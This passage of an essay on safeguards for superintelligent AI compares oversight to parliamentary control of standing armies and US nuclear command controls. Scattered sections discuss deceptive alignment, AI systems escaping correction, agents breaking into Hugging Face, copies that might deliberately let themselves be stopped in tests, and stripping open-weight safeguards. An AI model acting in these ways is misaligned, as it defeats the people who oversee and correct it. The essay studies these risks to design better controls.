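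| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | A six-month limit worked while social pressure backed it | No proven method; technical progress may help |
| Non-domination: can the governed contest its decisions? | European Commission | Governments, parliament and courts can check it, but political contestation is weak | The gap in ability gives it unchecked power; needs new theory |
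| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels can't? | The EU's "yellow card" for national parliaments | Twelve parliaments objected to a proposal in 2012; the Commission withdrew it without accepting their objections | Its successes invite wider powers; better design may help |
| Resilience: can the wider system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Reforms added layers, but one new body had no enforcement powers | Everything depends on one system; better design may help |

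Rost classifies failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, meaning they would arise however engineers built the system. A government could take away a general's missiles, but a superintelligence's power comes from the gap in ability between it and humans, so replacing officials or rewriting the mandate wouldn't remove it.

His most useful finding for the design of safeguards is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all fail at once under a superintelligence if its overseers couldn't evaluate what it does. By contrast, legislators can still question the governor of a secretive central bank and refuse to reappoint her. Because the three failures would have a common cause, adding a court and an auditor to a parliamentary committee won't help much if none of them can tell a good decision from a bad one.

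Overseers might judge the system by its results, as patients judge a surgeon. Rost thinks this is the most promising path to legitimacy, but it requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. A superintelligence might change so much that nobody could estimate that, and it could influence the measures people use to judge it. Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet inspect from reasoning that they couldn't follow even with full access. Better tools could solve the first problem, and if that turned out to be the only one, he would withdraw his conclusion that legitimacy needs new theory.

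Rost's negative result is partly built in from the start, because he calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. Beyond that point, oversight fails by definition. Rost replies to this objection that his requirements give different results for different existing institutions, but that is only a partial answer. How capable a system has to be to reach that point is an empirical question, and overseers may do better than their own abilities suggest, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. They could also use other AI systems as checkers. Rost suggests that several systems checking one another might avoid dependence on a single one, but the checkers could share its faults.

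### Can a machine dominate anyone?

On Bryan's account, only intentional interference can count as domination. If a superintelligence has no will, any harm it does is closer to an accident, like a corroded circuit launching a missile. Even if everyone dies, Sparrow's complaint about domination then fails.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will*, gives three conditions for free will. The system must act on something like beliefs and goals, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and what it does must depend on those beliefs and goals. Someone who plans a crime meets these conditions, while a sleepwalker who causes an accident does not. To test a machine, List asks whether treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than treating it as a mechanism. A thermostat fails because the mechanical explanation is just as good and simpler. An AI system might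 pass if it is so complex that no mechanical explanation is practical. It need not be conscious, and its code may be deterministic. List doesn't try to settle whether any current system qualifies.

Pettit similarly defines an agent as anything that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of them. Even a team of lifeguards with a fixed set of plans counts as an agent, and it would dominate bathers if it had unlimited power to decide who could swim. Pettit has people and organised groups in mind, but his definition doesn't exclude machines. A superintelligence that could outwit its overseers would almost certainly meet it.

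Pettit adds that a dominator must know about its power. An AI that held an administrator's password without realising what it opened would therefore not dominate anyone until it found out. That may be right as an account of freedom, but it is a poor rule for security, because the operators should cancel the password whether or not the AI knows what it opens.

Whether a system looks for another route when something blocks it matters more for designing safeguards than whether it has a will. A corroded circuit doesn't look for another route, but a system pursuing a goal may find one that its operators never intended, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Engineers can test for this behavior without deciding whether the system has a will. If the system does adapt, they should treat it like the attackers described earlier, against whom an average failure rate means little.

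### Obedience as a check

If an AI has something like a will, its developer might train it to obey. Such training lowers $w$, the chance that the AI comes to want to cause harm. But the chance that it succeeds if it tries, $s$, stays close to 1 if nothing else restrains it.

List discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. An AI that obeys because of its training is in much the same position. Its obedience may be very reliable, but republicans would call this good character, because it protects people only while the AI's values stay as they are.

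Sparrow thinks a design that made disobedience impossible would be different, but he also says that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people would still dominate them. The two are hard to distinguish if the design works by controlling what the AI can want. In practice, it matters more what could undo the restriction. If a cunning prompt, retraining or the AI itself could remove it, it is no better a safeguard than the AI's good character. If people outside the AI maintain it and the AI can't alter it, it is at least a partial check.

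Rost considers four ways to get a superintelligence to accept correction:

- It might sincerely value being corrected, but then its makers must already have solved the problem of giving it the right values.
- Its architecture might make escape impossible however clever it was, but nobody has demonstrated this for such a capable system.
- It might be too weak to escape, in which case it isn't the superintelligence under discussion.
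- It might decide for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile.

The last of these would protect people only as long as the AI kept that opinion. Cincinnatus, appointed dictator of Rome in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days, but Rost points out that Roman dictators lived among people who could punish them for staying on.

Developers can test a model's character more thoroughly than anyone can test a general's, because they can put the same model through thousands of simulated temptations. But the model might behave well only while it is being evaluated, which AI researchers call deceptive alignment. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a developer that uses several to guard one another risks a common-cause failure. If there is a 1% chance that training left a model with a hidden willingness to disobey, the chance that ten identical copies all have it is still 1%.

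With less capable systems, a developer can measure $s$ directly by training a copy to disobey, running it on an isolated network, and seeing whether the access limits, monitoring and shutdown procedures stop it. If they do, they are a real check, because they worked against a system trying to get past them. With a superintelligence, the test would be dangerous, and the copy might deliberately let itself be stopped. Developers therefore have to run these tests, and fix the weaknesses they find, while people can still stop the system.

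## How Parliament accepted a standing army

No country has yet lived with a superintelligence, but many have long lived with armies that could overthrow their governments. A standing army, which a state maintains in peacetime, can defend the country but can also surround the parliament and dictate terms. Between 1697 and 1699, English politicians argued over whether a free country could have one, and British and American law still follow the compromise they reached.

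In September 1697 the Treaty of Ryswick ended nine years of war with Louis XIV's France. William III expected the fighting to resume. According to *Writings on Standing Armies* (Womersley, 2020), he was privately determined to keep his army of at least 87,000 men. A coalition of Tories and dissident Whigs, who agreed on little else, opposed him. Some remembered Oliver Cromwell's soldiers, and others those of James II, the king William had replaced in 1688.

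Taxation made the question more urgent. Earlier Parliaments could limit a king's army by refusing him extra money. During the war, however, the government had learned to borrow large sums against regular taxes. Womersley argues that the government could support a peacetime army out of taxation for the first time in English history.

### Fifty guards and a good king

John Trenchard and Walter Moyle opened the campaign in October 1697 with a pamphlet that Womersley reprints. They argued that English freedom rested on a balance between king, Lords and Commons, in which each needed the others. A king short of money had to summon Parliament, which could then air its grievances and call powerful offenders to account, but a king with an army could take what he wanted. They thought the only safe force was a militia of property owners, because its members would have to attack their own interests to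 destroy the constitution.

Trenchard and Moyle praised William lavishly, but they thought the country shouldn't trust him with any power that it wouldn't leave to his successors. In a 1698 passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Trenchard on the dangers posed by a standing army (1698)*, Trenchard argued more generally that a government, however good its prince, is free only if it is "so constituted, that no one can be a Tyrant if he would". Pettit made the same argument about the kindly master three centuries later, and Trenchard's own example of a kindly master comes from Cicero.

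He adds that such a power commonly makes its holder a tyrant if he wasn't one already. If he is right, the chance that a holder comes to want to do harm ($w$) depends partly on how easily he could succeed ($s$). Someone's good character before he had the power is then weaker evidence of how he will behave with it.

Supporters of the army said that 15,000 or 20,000 men were a handful in such a populous country. Trenchard and Moyle replied that the people could not assemble a force to match them. England had few fortified towns, the king held those, and only he could call out the militia, so a few regiments could crush any uprising before it grew. They cited Pisistratus, who needed only fifty guards to make himself tyrant of Athens.

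Trenchard and Moyle's history is selective, since they collected examples of commanders who had seized power and ignored those who hadn't. Venice and the Dutch Republic didn't fit their argument, because both had large armies and were still free. The two writers explained that these states quartered their mercenaries away from the main cities, which citizens defended. They also conceded that an army might be compatible with freedom in a republic, where the people can dismiss the generals, but not under a king who is general for life. These exceptions weaken the claim that liberty and an army can never coexist, and suggest that much depends on where the army is and who can dismiss its commander.

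### The case for keeping soldiers

Some defenders simply asked for trust. *The Case Of a Standing Army Freely and Impartially Stated* assured readers that the king would never intend, and Parliament would never consent to, anything that wasn't for the nation's good. Trenchard had already explained why he wouldn't accept such assurances.

The stronger reply was that France was still dangerous. A militia needed time to assemble and train, and the navy couldn't guarantee it. In 1688 the wind that carried William's invasion fleet to Devon also kept James's ships in the Thames estuary. John Somers, the Lord Chancellor, therefore defended a limited force that Parliament would approve one year at a time.

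Daniel Defoe (1698) based his case in *An Argument Showing, That a Standing Army, With Consent of Parliament* on that consent. He argued that because Parliament controlled taxation, it would also control any army funded by taxes. He called his opponents' principle "Destructive of the Essential Safety of the Kingdom".

Control of the money is a good check on a king who needs soldiers for years, but it does little to stop one who can seize power in a day. In 1653 Cromwell expelled Parliament with an army that Parliament had raised. A legislature that relies on its control of the money therefore also has to keep the army small enough, or far enough away, that it can't overpower the legislature in a day.

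### Consent, numbers, money and discipline

The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it unlawful to keep an army in England in peacetime without Parliament's consent. It set no maximum size and, as Womersley notes, didn't apply to Ireland. According to *The Role of King William III of England in the Standing Army Controversy*, the dispute of 1697–1699 was the first time anyone applied and tested this rule.

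Parliament then limited the size of the army. In December 1697 the Commons voted to disband the regiments raised since 1680, and a newly elected House went further a year later. Under the *Disbanding the Army Act 1698*, the king could keep at most 7,000 men in England and Wales after 26 March 1699, and 12,000 in Ireland after 1 May, paid for by Ireland. The total of 19,000 was less than a quarter of the force he had wanted to keep.

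All the soldiers had to be natural-born subjects, so William lost his Dutch Guards, who had served him for years and might have been more loyal to him than to Parliament. *The fourth parliament of King William*, on British History Online, describes him as very uneasy about the bill but unwilling to fight the Commons over it.

The Act's enforcement clauses targeted the people the king would need to evade it. He had to publish the exact number of men in each regiment he kept. Any officer who went on commanding disbanded men, and anyone who countersigned an order to keep them together, faced forfeiture of his property and lost the right to sue or make a will. Two days after disbanding, ordinary soldiers could no longer stay together in groups of more than ten. Parliament also authorised a loan of £800,000, to be used first to pay the men off, since unpaid soldiers have a reason not to go home.

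These rules made it harder for conspirators to become what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team. A minister who countersigned an illegal order in 1699 would have risked his whole estate, and the king would have risked exposure by asking him to do it.

Parliament granted money for the army and the power to discipline soldiers only temporarily. After the Royal Scots regiment mutinied in 1689, Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act, which let courts martial punish mutiny and desertion. When the Act expired, the king had to ask Parliament for another.

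A power that expires is easier to withdraw than a permanent one. If Parliament had authorised the army permanently, a king who wanted to keep it could have refused his assent to a repeal. Because the authority expired, he needed both Houses to renew it, and either could stop him by doing nothing.

Letting one power lapse may not be enough to restrain an army, though. No Mutiny Act was in force for several years from 1698, and the army, by then much smaller, carried on without one. Parliament's limits on the army's funding and size seem to have mattered more in those years.

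The cuts also weakened William's position in his negotiations with France, and by May 1702 England was at war again and had to rebuild its army. The army's defenders had been right about the foreign danger. But Parliament could enlarge the army when war came, which would have been much harder if it had turned Trenchard and Moyle's position into a permanent ban.

Parliament still regularly renews its consent to a standing army. The Ministry of Defence (2026) describes an Armed Forces Bill every five years as the modern form of this consent, and both Houses approve the law's continuation in the years between. Forces News' *The 300-year-old rule that maintains the legality of Britain's Armed Forces* explains that if the law lapsed, the forces would keep their people and equipment, but courts martial couldn't sit and commanding officers couldn't lawfully punish misconduct.

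The current authority expires in December 2026, and UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) was still passing between the Houses in late November. Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reports that the Lords voted 259 to 173 in October to amend the bill to require better housing for personnel in single accommodation. Nobody in that debate threatened to disband the army. No Parliament has refused to renew the present Act, which may mean that the threat of refusal works or that renewal has become a formality.

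### Two years at a time

Americans inherited the English fear of standing armies. The US Constitution lets Congress raise and support armies but limits each appropriation for them to two years. The navy has no such limit, since ships are of little use for occupying an inland town.

Critics of the proposed Constitution wanted a ban on peacetime armies. Alexander Hamilton answered them in numbers 24 to 26 of *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays from 1787 and 1788 that argued for ratification. In number 24 he pointed out that the Constitution gave the legislature, not the president, the power to raise armies. He added that the country needed garrisons on its western frontier, with British and Spanish territory nearby.

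In Federalist No. 25, Hamilton argued that a ban on peacetime armies would leave the country unable to prepare for an attack until an enemy had invaded. He also thought it would fail in practice, as it had in Pennsylvania, which raised troops in peacetime even though its declaration of rights said that standing armies ought not to exist then. Each such breach, he thought, even a necessary one, made it easier for rulers to break other constitutional rules. This is a good argument against safeguards so strict that officials will have to ignore them in an emergency.

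Number 26 explains how the two-year limit was meant to work. Congress would have to debate the army at least once every two years and vote on it in front of the electorate. An army big enough to threaten the nation's liberty would take years to build, so anyone plotting to build one would need "a continued conspiracy for a series of time". The conspiracy would have to survive several elections, and each new member of Congress could expose it. Hamilton said that if people believed every new member would join the plot on arrival, they shouldn't delegate power to anyone.

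The limit also strengthens Congress against the president. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to repeal a permanent authorisation over his veto, but a simple majority in one chamber is enough to let an appropriation expire. However, the government's lawyers concluded in 1904 and again in 1948 that the limit didn't apply to money for weapons and equipment. That exception mattered less when an army's strength lay mainly in its soldiers, because the government had to keep paying them.

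### Designing for knaves

In his essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume turned this way of thinking into the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave, with no aim but his private interest. Hume didn't think most people were knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He argued that this happens because people behave worse in groups. A concern for honour restrains individuals, but a party member can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves the party. Since assemblies decide by majority, a self-interested majority is enough to make the whole body act selfishly.

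The settlement of 1699 followed the same principle. Members of Parliament could believe that William was honest and still limit his army as if he weren't. In the formula, a designer who follows Hume sets $w$ to 1 and asks what $s$ would be.

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey objected in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that people treated as knaves may start to behave like them. People who act out of public spirit may stop caring when the rules imply that they can't be trusted. Frey found less tax evasion in Swiss cantons where citizens had more direct say in government, and he connected this with the greater trust that authorities there showed taxpayers. He and Felix Oberholzer-Gee also asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository nearby. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when offered compensation.

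Neither finding is about officers with access to weapons, and the second concerns payments rather than controls. Crowding out also matters less when the control works well. Suppose a lock cuts a disloyal officer's chance of success from 90% to 1%. Even if resentment of the lock made disloyal officers fifty times as common, the total risk would fall by over 40%. But a weak rule that cut the chance only from 90% to 60% would leave the total risk unchanged if disloyalty became one and a half times as common. These calculations leave out loyal officers who stop reporting problems because they feel insulted, which could be a larger loss.

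Pettit shares Frey's worry, although his theory of freedom might seem to favour rules for knaves. In *Republicanism* (1997) he proposes designing institutions around people who are already inclined to comply, then adding protection against the rest. He would start with screens, which affect who gets an office and what options they have there. Next he would use sanctions that don't insult honest people, such as the good or bad opinion of colleagues who can see their work. He would keep heavy penalties in reserve for the occasional knave.

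Pettit's approach works best for routine conduct, where institutions can correct small offences before they grow. It helps less against someone whose first serious offence could be a coup or a massacre. The screen on options matters most in such cases, because it can remove the dangerous option from everyone without accusing anyone. A rule that binds every king, or a lock that every officer needs a colleague to open, is less insulting than a measure that singles out a suspect. Parliament's treatment of the Dutch Guards was closer to an accusation, and William took it badly.

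### If societies can live with armies

Some people argue that institutions could manage the danger of very powerful AI in few hands, as they already do with armies. Rich democracies keep professional forces that could overpower their citizens, and several also have nuclear weapons. Yet these countries are among the freest in history, and they spend most of their taxes on things like pensions and health care rather than on enriching their rulers.

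The history partly supports this, since Trenchard and Moyle wrongly predicted that even 20,000 men would ruin English liberty. But some armies do seize power, and those that don't are held back by restraints that might not apply to AI.

The most important safeguard is the army's dependence on money that other people control. An army has to be paid and fed every month, and a government that turns it on the population damages the economy that pays for it. If AI did most of a country's productive work, its rulers could repress people without losing much income. Oil has had a similar effect in some countries, because it stays in the ground whatever happens to the population. Norway shows that this isn't inevitable, but it was a stable democracy with a capable state before it found oil. Private AI developers don't depend on a legislature for their income even now.

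Limits on the army's size worked because Parliament could count regiments and send the men home. Model weights can be copied, and a copy can still run after the legal authority to use it ends. Letting military law lapse also restrains an army only because soldiers and officers care whether their orders are lawful, and some would refuse unlawful ones. An AI system would add to this check only if its developers had trained it to refuse unlawful orders and nobody could undo the training.

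Hamilton's argument also assumed that a dangerous army would grow slowly enough for voters to notice. Frontier developers can replace a model several times in two years, so a legislature that reviewed models on his timetable might be approving systems that no longer existed.

A government could still imitate parts of the settlement. It could make permission to run the most capable models expire every few months, and punish the executives and engineers who kept a model running without it. For this to work, inspectors would need to know where the models were running, and the government would need a way to cut off those computers if a developer ignored the deadline.

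## How the United States controls its nuclear weapons

Parliament restrained the army by controlling its funding and size. These controls are too slow for nuclear weapons, because one crew could destroy a city before a legislature had time to meet. The United States therefore relies mostly on controls over the weapons and the people who handle them.

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, sets out the basic requirement that a weapon must always work when the president has authorised its use and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

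Nuclear weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise, but these two demands conflict. Lewis and Tertrais credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma (*Pressing the Button*, 2019). Requiring a code from headquarters stops a rebellious crew from firing, but it also stops a loyal one if the enemy destroys headquarters before anyone sends the code. The government could hand out the code in advance, but then it would have to trust every crew. The United States tries to meet both demands with a network that links the president to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the network consists of 250 separate systems.

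### Locks, pairs and screening

The Department of Defense uses fixed probability limits for accidents, like those in aviation. Until a weapon receives its arming signals, its chance of detonating must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Engineers meet these limits partly with two kinds of component. A "stronglink" blocks electricity from the firing system until it receives a particular pattern of pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. A "weaklink" is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that engineers design to break before the stronglink does. A fire hot enough to break the stronglink should therefore already have disabled the weapon.

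The chapter gives no such figure for people who deliberately misuse a weapon. It describes several safeguards against them, three of which matter most here.

Coded locks protect against people who have a weapon but no authority to use it, such as thieves or a mutinous unit. A permissive action link keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Missile, submarine and bomber crews also need a code from outside the crew before they can launch. These locks don't stop someone who holds the code legitimately.

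The two-person rule protects against a lone insider. Whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, at least two screened people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Personnel screening is meant to keep unstable or disloyal people away from the weapons. Officials investigate each candidate's background, health and work record, and they reassess people who already have the job. In the earlier formula, screening lowers $w$, the chance that a holder wants to cause harm, while locks and the two-person rule lower $s$, the chance that he succeeds. Screening alone would fail the robustness standard because a reliable officer can become unreliable between assessments.

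### When two officers are not independent

Suppose 1 officer in 1,000 would misuse a weapon if he could. If commanders pair officers at random and the officers don't influence each other, both will be willing in 1 pair in a million ($0.001^2$).

A willing officer might recruit his partner, though. Let $p$ be the share of officers who are willing and $r$ the chance that one of them can talk an unwilling partner round. The chance that a pair misuses the weapon is then

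$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)r.$$

If $r$ is 10%, this comes to about 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the original figure. Even an $r$ of 1 in 2,000 doubles the original figure. The strength of the two-person rule therefore depends much more on how hard it is to recruit a partner than on how rarely two bad officers meet by chance.

Commanders could change the pairs often, so that a recruiter has little time to persuade a partner. But each officer would then work with more partners. In a force of 1,000 officers with permanent partners, the chance that any of the 500 pairs consists of two willing officers is about 1 in 2,000. If partners change at random every day, the chance that two willing officers share a shift within 1,000 days is about 1 in 5. Changing partners is probably still worthwhile if officers report improper approaches, because two willing officers on the same shift would still have to discover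 each other's intentions.

The two-person rule offers the least protection when both officers obey the same order. If each would carry out an apparently authentic order 99 times in 100, both would do so about 98% of the time, however unwise the order was. This obedience is intentional, because the weapons must always work when the president orders their use.

### The president alone

The two-person rule does not apply to the president's own decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. He doesn't need the agreement of Congress or the military, and neither can overrule the order. He identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes that he reportedly carries on a card. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) says this authority rests partly on statutes and partly on the president's constitutional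 role as commander-in-chief. Congress could at least amend the statutes.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons from the ability to do so. The president has the authority, but many officers share the ability, and they may refuse an unlawful order. At least one submarine captain has indicated he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order arrived in peacetime. But Lewis and Tertrais expect officers to obey in the vast majority of cases, and they think even a completely irrational order might go through during a crisis.

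The case for sole authority is mainly that a president may have little time to decide. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Waiting for a second person's consent would use up some of that time, and an enemy could try to prevent retaliation by killing that person or cutting off communications. An enemy that expected this to work would have more reason to attack. Defenders of the present system add that the president can always wait for better information.

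This argument is much weaker if the United States is the first to use nuclear weapons, which American policy has never ruled out, because the president would then usually have time to consult. Critics also worry that a president might retaliate too quickly after a warning. The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and a president who retaliated within half an hour of one would have started a nuclear war by mistake.

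The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* says that practically every nuclear-armed state seems to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to one leader. But Lewis and Tertrais write that parliamentary systems such as Britain's and India's emphasise collective decisions, even where the prime minister has the legal authority to decide alone. They found no evidence that adversaries consider such countries less likely to retaliate.

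Lewis and Tertrais propose that Congress require the president, when time allows, to consult at least the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None of them would have a veto, so their advice might correct a mistaken president but wouldn't stop a determined one. Requiring the vice president's consent for first use would be a real check, because the president can't dismiss the vice president, and it wouldn't slow retaliation. But a president could evade the rule by claiming that an attack was already under way, so somebody independent would have to confirm the attack.

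### Six warheads that nobody missed

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. The pilots didn't know the warheads were there, and nobody noticed for over 36 hours that they were missing. Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in the hearing published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) that each warhead was about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

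The flight was part of a routine programme to move cruise missiles without their warheads. The *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, traces the mistake to a change in which pylons would fly. The bomber was due to carry two pylons, racks of six missiles each. Staff at Minot decided to replace one with a pylon whose parts were closer to their expiry dates, and they changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work. The crews therefore collected the original pylon, which still had its warheads because nobody had prepared it for the flight.

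Several people could have caught the error before take-off:

- The crew that opened the storage building didn't properly check which missiles had warheads.
- A deputy maintenance chief noticed the discrepancy in the pylon's number but didn't report it to his supervisor.
- The scheduling office let the pylon leave without verifying its status.
- The driver who towed it to the aircraft didn't check the missiles.
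- The airman who inspected the load looked at only one of the two pylons, the one without warheads.
- The aircraft commander didn't make sure that someone had checked every missile.

The Air Force normally posts extra guards around an aircraft with nuclear weapons aboard, but it posted none at Minot. After the aircraft landed at Barksdale, the missiles sat unnoticed for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008). The crew that came to collect them followed the correct procedure and found the warheads.

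An Air Force general told the senators that the weapons had never been unsafe. He may have been right about detonation, since the barriers inside a warhead work whether or not the crew knows the warhead is aboard. But Levin pointed out that the pilots might have jettisoned the missiles in bad weather without realising what they were dropping.

The checks had been getting weaker for years. The first check in the storage building should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had begun hooking up the trailer before it was finished. Minot had once used orange cones and placards on several sides of the pylon to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to record serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover. Some crews didn't think the instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.

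Most of these shortcuts would have done no visible harm, because missiles for these flights normally had no warheads. The false belief that the missiles on this pylon had none either was also a common-cause failure, because it could mislead every later group.

Inspectors hadn't noticed the decline either. Minot had passed all its earlier inspections, though the Defense Science Board found that some may have required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. In its first investigation, the Air Force blamed poor leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases. The Board traced the problem to more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear weapons across the Department of Defense, which had received credible warnings and done little about them. The Board's explanation seems better, since those airmen hadn't abolished the signed handovers.

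The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. Minot's bomb wing lost its nuclear certification until March 2008. New rules banned storing nuclear and conventional weapons in the same building. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had carried out 41 of about 128 recommendations by mid-2008. The Black Vault's document collection on the incident, *Bent Spear*, says that the Air Force's civilian and military heads resigned that June over this and other incidents. Another failure was the mistaken shipment of nuclear weapon components to Taiwan, which *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (Welch, Gold and colleagues) cites alongside Minot as a reason for reform. In October the Air Force announced a new command to control all its nuclear bombers and missiles.

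### Do more safeguards make an organisation safer?

Social scientists were already arguing about failures like this one. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow claimed that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee and where trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to stop it. Adding a safeguard to such a system also adds parts that can interact unexpectedly.

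The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a long series of close calls. In one, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. It had been monitoring the early-warning radar there so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If a bomb had exploded, it could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft, which would have looked like a Soviet attack. The extra safeguard had created a new way for a war to start by accident. Sagan also argued that people may take less care when they know others will check their work, and that organisations tend to hide their mistakes.

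Researchers of high-reliability organisations, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work every day with few serious accidents. They credited backup staff and equipment, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which even junior people can stop an operation. On a carrier, for example, a low-ranking sailor who sees a hazard can halt a landing.

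The Minot incident fits Perrow's theory poorly, because towing missiles to a bomber is slow and fairly simple. It fits Sagan's account better, since each group may have relied on the others, and one man saw the discrepancy and didn't report it. But the high-reliability researchers could cite the crew at Barksdale, who did their job properly, and the land-based missile force. That force still required signed handovers, and the Defense Science Board found that it had remained focused on its mission.

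The overall record doesn't settle the dispute. No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authorisation, but by the rule of three, about 80 years without such a detonation show only that the yearly risk is probably below 4%. The two sides also disagree less about Minot than one might expect. Good habits can make an organisation very reliable, but someone has to maintain them, and commanders stopped doing so when nuclear war seemed less likely. More inspections are not always the remedy. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*, an account of a later review, reports that the Board recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units about three and a half years after Minot, although the Board still found serious problems.

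### Chips and uranium

AI companies can copy some nuclear safeguards directly, for example by applying the two-person rule to model weight access. It is less clear whether governments can stop dangerous AI from spreading, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons.

Nuclear powers limited the spread of the bomb partly by controlling uranium, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments control advanced AI chips in the same way. Governments would track the chips and stop smugglers, while developers would protect their model weights and make their systems refuse dangerous requests. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) agrees that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and says that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed to build AI models.

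Supporters of the comparison can also point out that bitter enemies agreed on nuclear safeguards. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. But Fujimoto and Benz concede that no comparable test can reveal whether an AI system will be harmful. They also note that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

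Klyman and Piliero's main doubts are about the line between civilian and military use. A nuclear power station can run without producing bomb-grade material, so inspectors know what to look for. But an AI system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and cheaply remove the model's safeguards with further training.

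In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. The main techniques are public, and other states can match the best systems within months. They say governments would eventually need to license new models and limit open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to keep dangerous abilities scarce. They would rather make society harder to attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software. They admit that the US government has been bad at this work.

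In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that the most advanced AI systems keep getting more expensive to build, but the cost of building a system with any fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox, falls quickly. She imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

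If a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus cost $1 billion to train, and the cost fell by three-quarters each year, it would cost about $1 million after five years. A government might supervise the few companies that can spend a billion dollars on a model, but thousands of organisations could afford the cheaper one.

Most estimates put open-weight models months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap between the frontier and publicly available abilities is "at most a few months". The lag may be larger by other measures. The leading closed model scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests (Artificial Analysis, September 2026). That month, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own open-weight model, ahead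 of the other open-weight models in its comparison. A difference in points doesn't convert directly into months, and neither figure measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", which governments should use to prepare defences. She supports modest measures to lengthen it, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. But a few months is little time for institutions to adapt. About nine months after Minot, the Air Force had carried out only roughly a third of the recommendations, even though it was reforming a single service that took orders. Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by even a year could therefore be valuable, although the ability would still spread eventually.

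The lack of a bottleneck matters less for some other dangers. Toner excludes the risk that people lose control of AI from her argument, and she thinks limits on chips are more realistic when they target the largest computing clusters. Letting one executive control the newest model would also be unsafe even if others could cheaply copy last year's. Locks and second signatures would therefore still be useful inside a frontier developer, even if the government couldn't stop other companies from catching up.

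### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues also want to adapt nuclear deterrence. They expect that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or lose control of it. Other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. These states could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training process, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Knowing this, each state would hesitate to try to build a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

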